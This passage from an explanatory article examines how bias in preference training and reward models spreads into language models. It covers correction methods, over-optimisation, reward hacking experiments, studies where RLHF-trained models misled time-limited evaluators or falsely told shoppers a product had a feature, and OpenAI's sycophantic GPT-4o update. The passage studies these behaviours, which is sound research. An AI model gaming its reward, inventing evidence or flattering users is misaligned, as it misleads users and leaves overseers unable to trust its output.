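Another approach is to change the reward model's training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took rejected answers from existing pairs, exaggerated one feature in each, and kept them labelled as worse. Further training on these pairs cut average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon, while miscalibration for agreement with the user rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Wang and colleagues credit some newer reward models' strong resistance to style to a carefully selected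 training set of 26 million pairs, drawn from 40 million.

Their own method, patterning, keeps the existing pairs and changes how much each one counts. They trained a reward model on about 74,500 Skywork pairs, then sampled many slightly altered copies that still fitted the data. For each copy, they recorded the loss on every training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench. If the copies that fit a pair well also tend to do well on Hard, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard performance. The susceptibility of the Hard loss to that pair, defined as the negative of the covariance between the two losses, estimates how the extra weight would change the Hard loss.

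Next they chose a target: a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Hard. Raising a loss on purpose sounds odd, but a model that relies on style does too well on Easy, where style gives the answer away. The new weight of each pair is

weight = 1 + α × s

where s is positive if emphasising the pair moves the losses towards the target and negative if it moves them away, and α sets the strength of the change. For the roughly 5% of pairs whose weight came out negative, the team swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. They then trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

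Accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points, from 42.4% to 56.6%, but accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0 points. Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on chat questions but barely changed on code. The worst side effect was a 44.1-point fall in Easy accuracy on harmless questions that sound dangerous. The correct answer to such a question is a full reply and the wrong one is usually a short refusal, so a reward model that has learned to penalise length will score the refusal higher more often.

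The team used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, so the 14.2-point gain is less impressive than a gain on an independent test. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark that the team also used when choosing settings. When the team set a separate target for each subject, accuracy rose by 10.2 points on Hard and fell by only 5.6 on Easy, but the loss on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3 points.

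### Editing the reward model itself

Developers can also adjust a reward model as it scores an answer, without changing its training. Fein and colleagues gave a reward model pairs of matching answers, one verbose and one concise, and averaged the difference in its internal activations, the numbers from which it computes the score. This average gave them a direction associated with verbosity, and they removed the part of every activation that lay along it.

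This reduced the biases about length and hedging, and lowered scores on RewardBench 2 by less than one point. After the correction for hedging, the models tended to favour a hedged answer on questions they got wrong and a direct one on questions they got right, as they should. The method failed for agreement with the user, because making a model less inclined to agree with mistaken users also made it less inclined to agree with users who were right.

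Shinoda and colleagues identified neurons in reward models whose activity followed length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type or words repeated from the question, and fixed each at its median value. In one example, FsfairX had favoured a long, well-formatted explanation of autumn leaves that invented an "autumn hormone" over a short, correct one, and the edit reversed that preference. Across RM-Bench Hard, though, accuracy rose by only 1.9 points for one reward model and fell by 0.8 for FsfairX.

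*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the last layer of a reward model, which turns the model's activations into a score. It prepares a separate edit for each of several features, such as length and confidence. For a new dataset, it applies the edits for the features that most affect the scores there, without knowing which answers people preferred. Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench Hard, by 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench, and by 18.0 points on a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons in which style conflicts with preference. All three tests set style against quality, so they can't measure how much accuracy is lost where the two agree. BiasReducer does limit that loss on ordinary preference pairs when it sets the strength of each edit.

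### When one bias replaces another

A correction can pass these tests and still harm the policy trained with it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in which the policy replaces one behaviour with another that the reward still favours.

Developers usually fit and check a correction on a fixed set of existing answers. The policy then trains on the corrected reward and writes different answers, which the check didn't cover. Correcting for one style feature can also affect another. A hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" adds words, so a length penalty rewards the policy for dropping it, and reward models tend to score the more confident wording higher.

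Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set can rule this out. They construct four cases with the same reward, correction and test answers, and change only the starting model. Every benchmark score is then identical in all four, even if the developer somehow knows the true quality of each test answer. After training, however, the outcomes differ:

- In one case, the policy improves and no other bias grows.
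- In another, it improves overall but takes on a new bias.
- In a third, it takes on a new bias without improving, and may get worse.
- In the last, it gets worse because the correction removed something useful.

The proof shows that these outcomes are possible, but not how common they are. To tell which one has occurred, a developer has to train policies on both the original and the corrected reward, then compare the policies' answers for quality and for changes in other features.

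The team also produced a substitution in practice. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO and a leading reward model, and subtracted a charge for length:

corrected reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They ran the training four times at each of three settings of λ: 0, 4 and 8. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and that confidence became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, fell from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. With no length penalty (λ = 0), training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the fall in accuracy.

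A shift towards confidence may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, and shorter answers may also have left the model less room to reason. The reward model was also one of those that already gave lower scores to verbose correct answers to maths problems, so a further penalty may have overcorrected. The experiment used only one small policy and one reward model. Still, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the correction a success.

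Lamparth and colleagues found a similar problem with the locally weighted regression that overshot on FsfairX. Across all AlpacaEval prompts together, the correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But choosing an answer or training on one depends on comparing answers to the same prompt. In that comparison, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of those four the new bias was stronger than the old one.

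Benchmarks still have some value as predictors. RM-Bench reports a correlation of 0.55 between reward models' benchmark scores and the later performance of policies trained on them, but with only four reward models the result was not statistically significant. The BiasReducer team tested trained policies and found less verbosity and less sycophancy with no clear loss of quality, according to an AI judge. The judge did not rate expressed confidence, which had changed in the length-penalty experiment.

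### What the corrections leave out

The Normal comparisons in RM-Bench show how well a reward model recognises errors when style can't help or mislead it. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy after each correction. SteerRM, whose results Wang and colleagues quote, suppresses features inside the reward model that are associated with Markdown.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
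|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length penalty (FsfairX) | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 |
| Locally weighted length regression (FsfairX) | −28.8 | −1.6 | +30.3 |
| Neuron editing (FsfairX) | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Patterning, one target for all subjects | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Patterning, separate targets by subject | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 |
| SteerRM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 |

The corrections changed accuracy on Hard by up to 30 points, but never changed accuracy on Normal by more than 1.6. They mostly stopped style from outweighing differences in correctness that the reward model could already detect, without helping it detect more. Even on the chat questions, where patterning did best on Hard, the reward model still scored the wrong answer higher in about a quarter of Normal comparisons.

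Unless it can search, a reward model or judge has only the prompt, the answers and whatever it learned in training. None of these corrections adds a source or makes the model consult one it already has. Rewriting the polished answer about the bridge as plainly as the other would remove the advantage of its style, but the reward model would still have to compare the remark about road salt with the council's notice to mark it down.

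## How does a slight bias in the judgments become a strong habit in the model?

Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large change in behaviour. If 62% of raters prefer the polished answer about the bridge, the trained model can end up writing answers like it close to 100% of the time, at values of β (the weight of the KL penalty) that developers have used. The share depends on β and on how common such answers were before training.

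### How training multiplies the odds

DPO starts from the exact solution to the training goal, in which answer y has the probability

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model and Z, the average of exp(r/β) over its answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. If one answer scores d higher than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by exp(d/β).

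Suppose that 30% of the starting model's answers about the bridge are polished but contain an unsupported claim, and the other 70% are plain and supported. For simplicity, suppose also that every polished answer scores 0.5 more than every plain one. The starting odds of a polished answer are 30 to 70, or 0.43. At β = 0.25, training multiplies these odds by exp(0.5/0.25) ≈ 7.4, which raises the polished share to 76%. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(0.5/0.1) ≈ 148 and the share rises to 98%.

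At β = 1, the multiplier would be about 1.6, which matches the raters' own odds of 62 to 38. A smaller β raises those odds to the power 1/β, so β = 0.25 gives the fourth power and β = 0.1 the tenth.

Even a much smaller bias can matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate that a shift in raters' preferences from an even split to 53% creates a reward gap of about 0.12. At β = 0.1, that gap would raise the share of polished answers from 30% to 59%. They have not yet tested their hypothesis that distressing work shifts raters' preferences, but the arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share. Unlike independent mistakes, which tend to cancel out over thousands of labels, a shared bias remains.

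The KL penalty is too small to prevent the shift. If nothing else about the answers changes, raising the share of polished answers from 30% to 100% incurs a penalty of only 0.1 × ln(1/0.3) ≈ 0.12 at β = 0.1, while the average reward rises by 0.35. But PPO and similar algorithms only approximate the exact solution, and a run that stops early may fall well short of it.

### The general rule

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result that covers any behaviour with a bounded numerical measure. Let g(y) be that measure: here, 1 if an answer contains an unsupported claim and 0 if it doesn't. Then

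average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is over the starting model's answers. It is positive when answers with the behaviour tend to have larger values of exp(r/β), and only then does the behaviour become more common. (In the paper, β stands for the inverse of the β used here, so a larger value there means stronger optimisation.)

For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀). Here p is the behaviour's starting share, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/β) among answers with and without it. In the bridge example at β = 0.25, setting the plain answers' reward to 0 gives m₁ = 7.39 and m₀ = 1. The covariance is then 0.3 × 0.7 × 6.39 = 1.34, and Z is 2.92. Dividing the covariance by Z gives 0.46, which is the rise in the behaviour's share from 30% to 76%.

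Real scores vary within each group. If the variation is the same in both groups, m₁ and m₀ grow by the same factor and the result is still 76%.

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never shows the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively disappears when the starting model is confident in its knowledge whatever the user believes. But this also depends on β, as the same reward gap of 0.5 shows for different starting shares:

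| Polished share at the start | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 7% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 13% |

A model that rarely invents details is fairly safe under weak optimisation, but much less so under strong optimisation.

Comparing the average reward of each group can also give the wrong prediction. When β is large, the group with the higher average reward gains share. As β shrinks, the highest scores matter more, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a few extreme scores reverse the direction of the change. The same can happen in the bridge example. Suppose one in a hundred plain answers is exceptionally good and scores 2, while the other plain answers score 0 and the polished ones score 0.5. At β = 1, the polished share rises from 30% to 40%. At β = 0.25, it falls to 9%, because the exceptional plain answers make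 up most of the output.

The result is worse when raters catch only blatant inventions. Suppose that one polished answer in ten contains a blatant invention and scores 5 below the plain answers, while the other nine score 0.5 above them. The polished answers then have a slightly lower average reward than the plain ones. At β = 0.25, training still raises their share from 30% to 74%, because it removes the blatant inventions and makes subtle ones more common.

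Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops a behaviour from becoming more common. It subtracts β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every answer with the behaviour, whenever that number is positive. In the original bridge example the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the polished answers' advantage and leaves their share at 30%. Unsupported claims would then be as common as they were before training. The correction needs a detector for the behaviour, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The paper did not test this correction in training.

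### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can produce the same effect without changing the model. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If 30% of the model's answers are polished and every polished answer outscores every plain one, the user gets a plain answer only when all N are plain, so the chance of a polished answer is 1 − 0.7^N. That is 76% for four answers and 98% for eleven.

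Selection depends only on the ranking, so in this simplified case a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 0.5. With realistic scores, the effect depends on how large the lead is compared with the ordinary variation between answers. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the polished average is 0.5 higher, choosing the best of four raises the polished share from 30% to only 41%.

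Shapira and colleagues prove a matching theorem for this method. The change in the behaviour is

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the proportion of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. For large N, U^(N−1) is close to zero except for answers near the top of the ranking. A behaviour spreads if it is more common among those top answers than among the rest.

### What the experiments measured

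Shapira and colleagues tested their account by studying agreement with users' false beliefs. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to correct the mistake, then scored them all with open reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the correcting ones.

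Next they applied best-of-N selection to a different model's answers. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. Optimisation can therefore also improve accuracy, and the reward favoured accuracy on most of these prompts. A version of the same model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting model, but this comparison covers only one pair of models.

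The instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth, so part of the reward gap may come from an encouraging tone instead of agreement. They also did not measure unsupported claims in polished answers. The theorem covers those claims because it holds for any behaviour, but a developer would have to measure the reward gap and the starting share to get predictions for them.

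Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to the reward and watched it spread during training. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on scores from an AI judge, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. They tried four features on each of two datasets.

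The feature took over in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started sooner when it had tended to occur with good answers early in training. The team suspects that the features in the other two runs were too rare at the start, which is plausible because training can reinforce only the answers that the policy produces.

The takeover could make the model's answers much worse. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus for self-praise, but only 36.1 after training with it. The bonus was large, though. The team counted a score above 0.5, excluding the bonus, as success at the task, so self-praise alone could add as much to the score as the difference between failing and passing.

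### When further optimisation makes answers worse

In the bridge example, the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, so the only errors are in the preferences themselves. Real reward models also make their own mistakes, and strong optimisation pushes the language model towards answers that they wrongly score highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the standard account of this problem.

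Gao and colleagues needed so many measurements that human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. They treated its "gold" score as the true quality of an answer. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on those pairs, and then optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell, which Gao and colleagues call over-optimisation.

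With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The first term is the early gain, and the second is the loss that eventually overtakes it. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the loss. The KL penalty worked like stopping early. It did not measurably improve the gold score at any distance from the starting model, although the team warns that this may depend on their settings.

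The design leaves out the raters' own mistakes. If people prefer an invented detail about road salt, a gold model that copies their preferences will score answers higher for including it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this second source of over-optimisation, which includes raters choosing answers that only appear to be what they want. The gold score could then keep rising while the answers become less well supported.

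Over-optimisation also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Adding a correction for length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

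More preference data helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no more true improvement and risks making answers worse. To double the improvement that the data allow, a developer would need roughly the fourth power of the original number of comparisons. In the experiments, the best gold score followed the predicted dependence on M closely, even after random noise had changed about a third of the labels. Random noise is an easier problem than a bias that all the raters share.

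*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error in the reward does no harm if it raises every score equally. Errors do damage when they favour particular kinds of answer.

AI judges make errors of this kind too. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on scores from GPT-4o mini, which checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models on separate questions. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. When the team randomly left out about half the criteria at each step, so that no single one earned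 a reward every time, the score fell by 16.4 points.

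## Does preference training make models more accurate or only more convincing?

Preference training can make a model's answers more accurate, more convincing, or both. In the most informative experiments, the outcome depended on whether the reward accounted for the evidence. When it didn't, training mostly made wrong answers harder to spot.

Researchers have to measure accuracy separately from raters' approval, because approval can rise whether answers become more accurate or only more convincing. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but some of that lead could have come from persuasive writing alone.

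### InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 but not on imitation alone

Raters found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text. People often cite these figures as evidence that RLHF reduces hallucination.

However, supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage, came before preference training, and either could have produced the improvement. GPT-3 was also a weak baseline because it often didn't attempt the task. When a user asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it wrote a list of similar requests.

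OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), also included results for the intermediate stage. The table shows OpenAI's figures, which combine results from models of different sizes.

| Measure | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented information (%) | 41.4 | 7.8 | 17.2 |
| TruthfulQA score (%, higher is better) | 22.4 | 20.6 | 41.3 |

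InstructGPT's 17.2% is a little lower than the 21% in the paper, but both are more than twice the 7.8% for supervised fine-tuning alone. Supervised fine-tuning produced all of the improvement over GPT-3, and preference training then reversed part of it.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, imitation made almost no difference to the score, while preference training doubled it. So in the same project, preference training improved factuality on one test but reduced faithfulness on another.

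The labelling instructions may explain the loss of faithfulness. Raters who put helpfulness first would tend to favour a fuller summary, even if it included a detail or two that wasn't in the source. The true loss could also be larger than the table shows, because contractors supplied the hallucination labels. If preference training made invented details harder to notice, the contractors would have missed more of them in InstructGPT's answers.

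The gain in factuality had exceptions too. The smallest InstructGPT model, at 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than GPT-3 at the same size. Preference training also lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP, two reading comprehension tests. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of this loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text, but the final model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP and the second version of SQuAD. Increasing the KL penalty never fully recovered the loss on these tests.

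An example from Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper shows how an answer can become more convincing without becoming much better. The prompt asks why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 replied with riddles about enlightenment and smelly feet. InstructGPT wrote that there was no clear answer but that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, though it added that no hard scientific evidence supports the theories. Nobody would believe GPT-3's answer, but InstructGPT's reads like a balanced summary of a real debate, even though the experts it mentions don't exist. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt to show how InstructGPT goes along with a false premise, so the example isn't evidence of how often this happens.

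### A loss of accuracy that began before preference training

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% after preference training, across four open models and two algorithms. This appears to be a relative fall, not 25 percentage points. The models had 1.4 to 7 billion parameters and were trained on an Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each model first learned to imitate the answers that raters had chosen, and was then trained with either PPO or DPO.

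Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss, before PPO or DPO began. The result is therefore weak evidence that optimising a reward makes models less truthful. It doesn't rule out raters' preferences as a cause, though, because the models were imitating answers that raters had picked. Another language model had written those answers, so they probably contained made-up claims. InstructGPT's contractors, by contrast, wrote their answers as examples of good behaviour.

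The tests also differed. Li and colleagues asked each model to pick the right answer from four or five options, where guessing would score 20–25%, while OpenAI had people judge answers that the models wrote. Li and colleagues expect larger models to show similar trends but didn't test any.

### Can evaluators still tell right from wrong?

Neither project tested whether people became worse at judging the answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did so by separating three rewards:

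- The true reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
- The human reward is the verdict of a person working within a time limit.
- The training reward is an automatic stand-in for the human verdict, and the only one of the three that the policy trains on.

If training raises the human reward but not the true one, the model has become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

The team used two kinds of task. QuALITY is a set of questions about long passages that average about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the team kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. APPS is a set of programming problems, each with tests (about 34 on average) that a correct program must pass.

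For QuALITY, the researchers trained one policy on each of two reward models. The "task-specific" one learned from people's verdicts on arguments about these passages, and the "general" one learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For APPS, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers gave a training reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward imitated people fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between different people's verdicts and 0.49 between the true reward and human verdicts.

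Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely changed. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

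| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after (%) | False-positive rate, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, readers did worse than chance at evaluating its answers. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, so a few gullible people can't explain the results. The evaluators didn't make less effort, either. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

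The evaluators' comments show what changed. The QuALITY models invented quotations before and after training, but the earlier quotations were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the reader accepted it because of the "statement and statistics". The trained model's arguments also contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed all of one student's tests but only 26.8% of the official tests.

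When the team also trained models on the true reward, correctness rose and the false-positive rate rose much less than before. On QuALITY, this reward gave no credit for the argument, so the explanations stayed unconvincing and readers often marked themselves unsure. This suggests that the large rise in false positives came from the choice of training reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

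### The missing stories

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll tried to build on this work and found two problems in the code for the QuALITY experiments. First, the code cut each story off after 482 tokens before giving it to the policy. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and most did not. Second, neither reward model received any of the story when scoring the policy's answers.

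The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, but training could still make the argument sound better. It is as if the chatbot had read only the first few words of the council's notice about the footbridge, and the reward model had read none of it.

When Fluri and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, the policy chose the same letter for about 98% of questions, A in some runs and B in others. The released model from before RLHF already chose B 88.5% of the time.

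To fix the experiment, they then switched to a model that could read longer texts, gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, and asked for the argument before the answer. Accuracy rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. (Their training curve for the new experiment starts lower, at 36%, and ends at 70%.)

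The repair restored the missing text but also changed the model and the format. To isolate the effect of the text, the team kept the new model and format but hid the stories again. Accuracy was much lower than with the full stories, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text can't fully explain the original result, although the team's summary attributes the reward hacking entirely to it. The new model or the new format must also have helped, but the team didn't test them separately. The team also told the policy in its prompts that a checker would mark each quotation as genuine or not, which gave it an incentive not to invent any.

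Fluri and colleagues had limited computing power and reran only the experiment with the general reward model. They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific version or the programming experiment. They found that the code for the programming experiment cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if such issues explained most of that experiment's effect.

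Wen and colleagues stand by their conclusion. They reply that common training software shortens texts in this way, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model, because people with limited time can't check a long article either. In their view, whether a training setup is intended to produce misleading behaviour is a matter of degree.

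The second point has some merit, because raters often judge answers without a source or without time to read one, and a reward model trained on their verdicts will reproduce their errors. But that doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the policy. The paper also presented its method as standard practice and didn't mention the missing text, so readers couldn't judge how realistic the method was.

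The rerun doesn't change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, only how to explain it. It does undermine the broader claim that ordinary RLHF doesn't improve accuracy on questions like these, since accuracy rose by 23 points once the policy and the reward model had access to the story. The programming result is better supported, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the use of a weak reward, based on two easy tests, was deliberate and disclosed.

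The run on the true reward complicates the criticism because it probably used the same shortened stories. If it did, the policy could improve even without the full text, and the reward was a bigger problem than the truncation.

Nobody has shown the repaired model's answers to people. More than a quarter of them were still wrong, and those errors could be more convincing than the ones the model made before training, which would make the model harder to check even though it is more accurate.

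### When the model has the facts and the user doesn't

In the original QuALITY experiments, the policy may have invented evidence because it had little else to use. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied an assistant that did have information to use. In a simulated shop, the assistant could see a table of product features, while the shopper could see only prices. The study compared Llama-3-8B, a small open model, before and after RLHF that rewarded the shopper's immediate satisfaction.

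In each of 1,200 scenarios, the team edited the table's entry for the cheapest product so that the feature the shopper wanted was listed as present, listed as absent, or left out. An AI judge then classified what the assistant told the shopper.

| The assistant's information about the feature | Claimed it was present, before RLHF (%) | Claimed it was present, after RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 | 97.8 |
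| Not listed | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Absent | 11.8 | 67.9 |

Training multiplied the odds of an unsupported claim by about 21 when the table did not list the feature, and the odds of a false claim by about 16 when the table listed it as absent.

The share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. A developer who looked only at those ratings would have thought the assistant had improved.

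Liang and colleagues also asked whether the model had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them. They put the same point to the model as a separate multiple-choice question and took the probability of its answer as its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is

1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is near 0 when the model's claims follow its beliefs and near 1 when they are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The team concludes that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. However, an assistant that says yes to nearly everything will tend to score higher for that reason alone, because its claims vary too little for its beliefs to explain much. The table is more direct evidence because it compares the assistant's claims with information that was available to the assistant.

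The team then estimated how much different kinds of misleading answer worsened shoppers' purchases. Unverified claims became much more common after RLHF, though each did about as much harm as before. Paltering, or misleading someone with literally true statements, also became more common, and each instance did nearly twice as much harm as before. For example, an assistant palters when it praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. Each of its claims may be supported, so checking them individually would not catch the problem.

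The shop setting was unusually likely to reward unverified claims, since the shopper couldn't check the feature and the reward came from immediate satisfaction. On two broader benchmarks, unverified claims increased much less, by 9.4% and 4.2%, compared with 55.6% in the shop. Those figures also depend on an AI judge. It matched the majority of human annotators 70% to 90% of the time, but the annotators agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. Classifying claims about a product feature should be more reliable, since it leaves less room for opinion.

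### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a related problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of the problem to a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

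Users who give a thumbs-up are rating answers to their own questions. They may want a particular answer, and they have no instructions to check anything. Annotators, by contrast, rate answers to other people's questions, and a developer can tell them to put truthfulness first or give them a source to check against. This may explain why Chatbot Arena's visitors favoured agreement with mistaken users more than Community Alignment's annotators did.

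Fluri and colleagues accept that optimising for users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products, but they doubt that the experiments on QuALITY show how strongly optimising for annotators' feedback has this effect. The GPT-4o case can't settle that question because OpenAI changed several things in the same update, including the use of memory and fresher data, and published no measurement of how the update affected factual accuracy.

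The case does show how approval can mislead a developer. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users and judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had added to the reward. The results of this trial and of the company's other automatic tests were good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it. At the time, OpenAI used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress, not to block a release. After withdrawing the update, it said hallucination and deception would become grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials looked good.

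## How can preference judgments be made to depend on the evidence?

A preference label shows whether an answer is supported only if someone checked the answers against the evidence. The rerun of the QuALITY experiment suggests that the usual training methods can work well once the judgments are better informed. A developer can ask raters to look for unsupported claims, give an AI judge a search engine, or check the answers separately and label the supported one as preferred.

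### Asking raters where the errors are

DeepMind, Google's AI lab, began showing raters evidence in 2022. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a model that backed each answer with a quotation from a source. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot that could search Google and whose interface could display the results as evidence for its answers. Sparrow's developers also split good behaviour into separate rules, such as staying on topic, so raters could judge responses against one rule at a time.

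Raters can still ignore evidence in front of them. In one test of GopherCite, raters compared its answers with top-rated answers from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. The team merged each GopherCite answer with its quotation so that the two sides looked alike. Raters chose GopherCite's answer 42.9% of the time, but the team noticed that they often judged answers by structure rather than content.

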